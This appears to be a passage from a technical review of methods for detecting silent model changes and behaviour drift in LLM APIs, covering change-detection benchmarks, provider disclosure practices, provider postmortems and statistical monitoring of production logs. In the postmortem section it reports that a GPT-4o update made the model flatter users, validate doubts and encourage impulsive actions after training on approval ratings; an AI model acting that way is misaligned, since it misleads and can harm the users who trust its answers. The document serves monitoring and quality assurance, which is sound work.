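Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure detectors' sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding noise, with each kind of change made at several sizes. They used it to compare three detectors on five open-weight models. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a larger statistic than a test on the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

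| Detector | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall advantage of log probabilities over algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log probabilities also detected much smaller changes. They reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 removed, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and the third method needed half.

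The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (separate model services) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. All but three suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed.

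These 37 alarms came from a threshold rule, not the shuffling test. The researchers compared each 24-hour window of live data with the one before it and reported a change when S was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. Nobody knows this rule's false-alarm probability. It uses a rolling baseline, so it could miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

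### A detector that needs only the output

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses only the output text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. But if two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one it chooses, so the answer varies. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

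The researchers find such "border inputs" by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On an extended version of TinyChange, five border inputs with three samples each gave an AUC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only output text reached 0.61 at that price, and 0.88 for $67.

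The method's simplest test reports a change whenever a token appears in one period but not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same token 25% of the time, so this test would often give a false alarm on a single prompt. For live monitoring, the researchers instead averaged the difference between distributions over several prompts and required it to stay high for at least four days. They sampled 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and flagged eight. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, showing that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

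Interest in such changes grew after a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions were explicitly different, so the study shows differences between releases rather than silent drift within one. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, nevertheless cites it as evidence of drift under an unchanged version name.

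### What providers disclose about updates

Operators who build on someone else's model may depend on the provider to tell them when it changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers and seven hosting companies. All nine providers offer versioned names and eight publish release notes, but only two publish a list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases over 19 months.

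None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited it, and the study measured disclosure rather than behaviour. An operator should therefore record the version name with every request, but an unchanged name does not prove that nothing has changed.

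### What fixed prompts avoid and what only logs can show

With fixed prompts, changes in the mix of users or in their reactions to the model cannot cause an alarm. The auditor also does not need to estimate how the model used to treat each type of request. This is why the auditor can detect a single step of fine-tuning by repeatedly sending a one-letter prompt. But users may not notice such a small change, and the test does not measure whether answers have become worse.

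Fixed prompts can also miss serious faults. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, an hourly probe reaches that server about once every five days, and 82% of 24-hour windows contain no affected probe responses. A probe of the API bypasses the system prompt, tools and long sessions of a product built on it. Providers can also block probes. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which prevented one-token tests there.

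Logs can show how many users a fault affected, which product it came from and whether tasks failed more often.

### Behaviour changes that providers have described

Providers have described several such faults in detail. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers August and September 2025, and the 2026 account of problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Few of these accounts include the share of traffic affected.

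| Change | In effect | Published share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | April 24–29, 2025 | None |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4–16, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted Claude output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | None |
| Claude's most probable token dropped | August 25 to September 4–12, 2025 | None |
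| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | None |
| Reasoning lost in resumed Claude Code sessions | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | None |
| Instruction to write shorter answers in Claude Code | April 16–20, 2026 | None |

An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. Training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, which OpenAI believes probably contributed to the problem. Approval ratings were also a poor way to monitor for sycophancy, because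 sycophancy could raise them.

A better moment condition would take only prompts in which users present a plan or belief, and use a frozen judge to score whether the model endorses one it should question. Suppose the judge flags 4% of these answers before the update and 8% after it. With 2,000 independent conversations a day, the rise would be about nine standard errors on the first day. OpenAI didn't conclude that something was wrong until the third day after the rollout began.

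The misrouted requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with a routine change in how it distributed traffic. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations. Scoring conversations automatically before their text is deleted would reduce the need for that access.

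An overall average would have been a weak detector here. Suppose 10% of ordinary requests fail and 30% of misrouted ones do. At 0.8% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points, less than the 0.28 points that the standard boundary in Example A can detect on its average path. But if the log identifies the server, the operator can require the same failure rate θ on both types:

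$$E[(S_t-\theta)\,Z_t]=0,\qquad E[(S_t-\theta)(1-Z_t)]=0,$$

where Z is 1 for the long-input servers. This has the same form as the weekday and weekend example, so a J test can check it without any baseline. With 5,000 requests an hour, 960 a day would be misrouted. Even if sticky sessions made the variance 3.7 times as large, the difference would be about seven standard errors after one day. The comparison should include only short requests, because long ones may be harder.

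The corrupted output included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The problem lasted 56.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.1, according to a company notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison adds that complaints about falling quality are often unfounded, which helps explain why a provider might hesitate to act on them. A suitable score for a drift detector is 1 if an answer contains a script that the prompt neither uses nor requests, and 0 otherwise. Because such answers are normally rare, a small increase is easy to notice. If the rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a service with 5,000 English requests an hour would see about 120 cases a day instead of 12. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

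**The dropped token** was harder to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. One moment condition could test for this directly. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to its top token, after adjusting for temperature and other sampling settings, and let D be 1 if the server chooses that token. Then

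$$E[D_t-p_t\mid \mathcal F_{t-1}]=0,$$

where $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ includes the prompt and all earlier tokens. The condition needs no baseline and holds whatever users ask, so it also suits a betting test. If the bug removed a top token with an average probability of 0.8 once in every 1,000 choices, and D − p had a standard deviation of 0.3, about 3.5 million tokens would reveal it at five standard errors. At 300 tokens per answer, that is less than three hours of traffic for the same service. The server must calculate p separately from the faulty code, or the error will appear in both terms and cancel.

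**The Claude Code changes** did not affect the API, so a probe of the API would have found nothing, but users noticed them. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled subscriptions and that an AI executive at AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. The first change was a deliberate reduction in reasoning effort, which made answers slightly less intelligent and much faster in Anthropic's tests. The number of reasoning tokens would have fallen at once, but the company already knew about the change. It needed to measure whether the loss in intelligence mattered, for example by tracking the success rate on difficult coding tasks.

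The bug in resumed sessions deleted old reasoning at every turn, which also stopped the system from reusing stored computation from the previous turn. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A monitor of how often resumed sessions reused stored computation could have detected the bug without assessing the quality of any answer. Internal testing missed the bug partly because two unrelated experiments hid its effect, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

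OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) used averages from production logs. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of other traffic. An indicator for the personality setting would therefore have located the source quickly. But users and a safety researcher noticed the habit before anyone counted the word, and few operators would have chosen its frequency in advance as a moment to monitor. The 175% figure also compares releases, and OpenAI gives no standard errors.

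Ordinary failures are much easier to notice than behaviour drift, because a failed request immediately returns an unambiguous error code, while a request that gets a worse answer still looks successful. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to several Claude models began returning errors on June 16, 2026, and that the company posted a public notice six minutes later.

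### What monitoring teams use now

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that most monitoring combines dashboards with automatic alerts. People still choose the alert thresholds and investigate the alarms. Common detection methods are fixed rules, measures of distance between distributions and, for generative AI, models that judge outputs. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation. The review covers publications, including 39 tool websites, so it may reflect what vendors offer better than what teams use.

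According to *The Dice Roll Method*, commercial tools for language models have settled on two statistics. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its usual critical values assume independent records and a single test, so the problems of correlated records and repeated looks apply. The other is the Population Stability Index,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_j (p_j-q_j)\log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

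where q and p are the old and new shares of records in each category. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable. For a refusal rate that starts at 4%, the index reaches 0.1 only when the rate has risen to about 12%. Yet with ten categories and 100 records in each sample, chance alone gives an average of about 0.18. A fixed threshold therefore misses important changes in large logs and gives constant false alarms in small ones.

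### Validating a monitor on real logs

TinyChange compares unchanged versions of a model with each other and then adds changes of known size, and a log monitor can be tested the same way. But TinyChange uses independent samples drawn in a laboratory, so an operator has to repeat the test on logs from real users, which have daily cycles and serial dependence.

The operator can repeat the earlier check with a complete monitor by replaying old records from unchanged periods. The operator first fixes the scores, judge, baseline length, boundary and planned run, and each replay then estimates its own baseline and variance. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm probability is below 5% takes at least 59 independent replays, with no alarm in any of them.

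Few operators have that much history, but they can build longer runs by drawing whole weeks at random from the clean periods and joining them. This preserves daily and weekly cycles and most short-term correlation, but breaks up trends that last for months. A thousand runs built from the same 30 weeks still contain only 30 weeks of evidence. Repeating the procedure on each half of those weeks separately gives some idea of how much the result depends on which weeks were used.

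Operators can test a detector by planting changes of graded size. The easiest method is to alter scores in a copy of the log, but this tests only the statistics, not the scoring. To test both, the operator can run a modified model on stored requests and substitute its answers in a random fraction of conversations. The modified model might have a different system prompt, lower numerical precision or a few steps of fine-tuning. Only the first answer in each conversation should be replaced, because later messages in the log respond to what the original model wrote. Testing whole conversations requires a small live experiment with a change that is unlikely to harm users.

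The fractions could double at each step from 1% to 16%, roughly the range in Anthropic's routing failure. Planting some of the changes in one customer's conversations would show whether a separate monitor for that customer detects them sooner than a monitor of the overall average. Some planted changes should be harmless, such as a shift in the mix of customers, to test whether the monitor mistakes them for drift.

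Reports of detection delay should include its uncertainty. Planted changes should begin at random times throughout the run, because many boundaries respond more slowly to late changes. In Example A, the expected delay in detecting a one-point rise at the start is about 395 hours, with a standard deviation of about 130 hours. The average over 40 independent runs would have a standard error of about 21 hours, so an observed average of 600 hours would mean that the theory does not describe the log.

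Results should include runs that end without an alarm. If a monitor detects 28 of 40 planted changes within 30 days, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. The average delay over those 28 runs would leave out the 12 changes not detected by then, so it is better to report the share detected after one day, one week and 30 days. An alarm before the planted change counts as false. Replaying the same weeks without the change also shows how many of the later alarms would have happened anyway.

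If the operator adjusts the boundary after seeing these results, the final figures should come from weeks that played no part in the adjustment.
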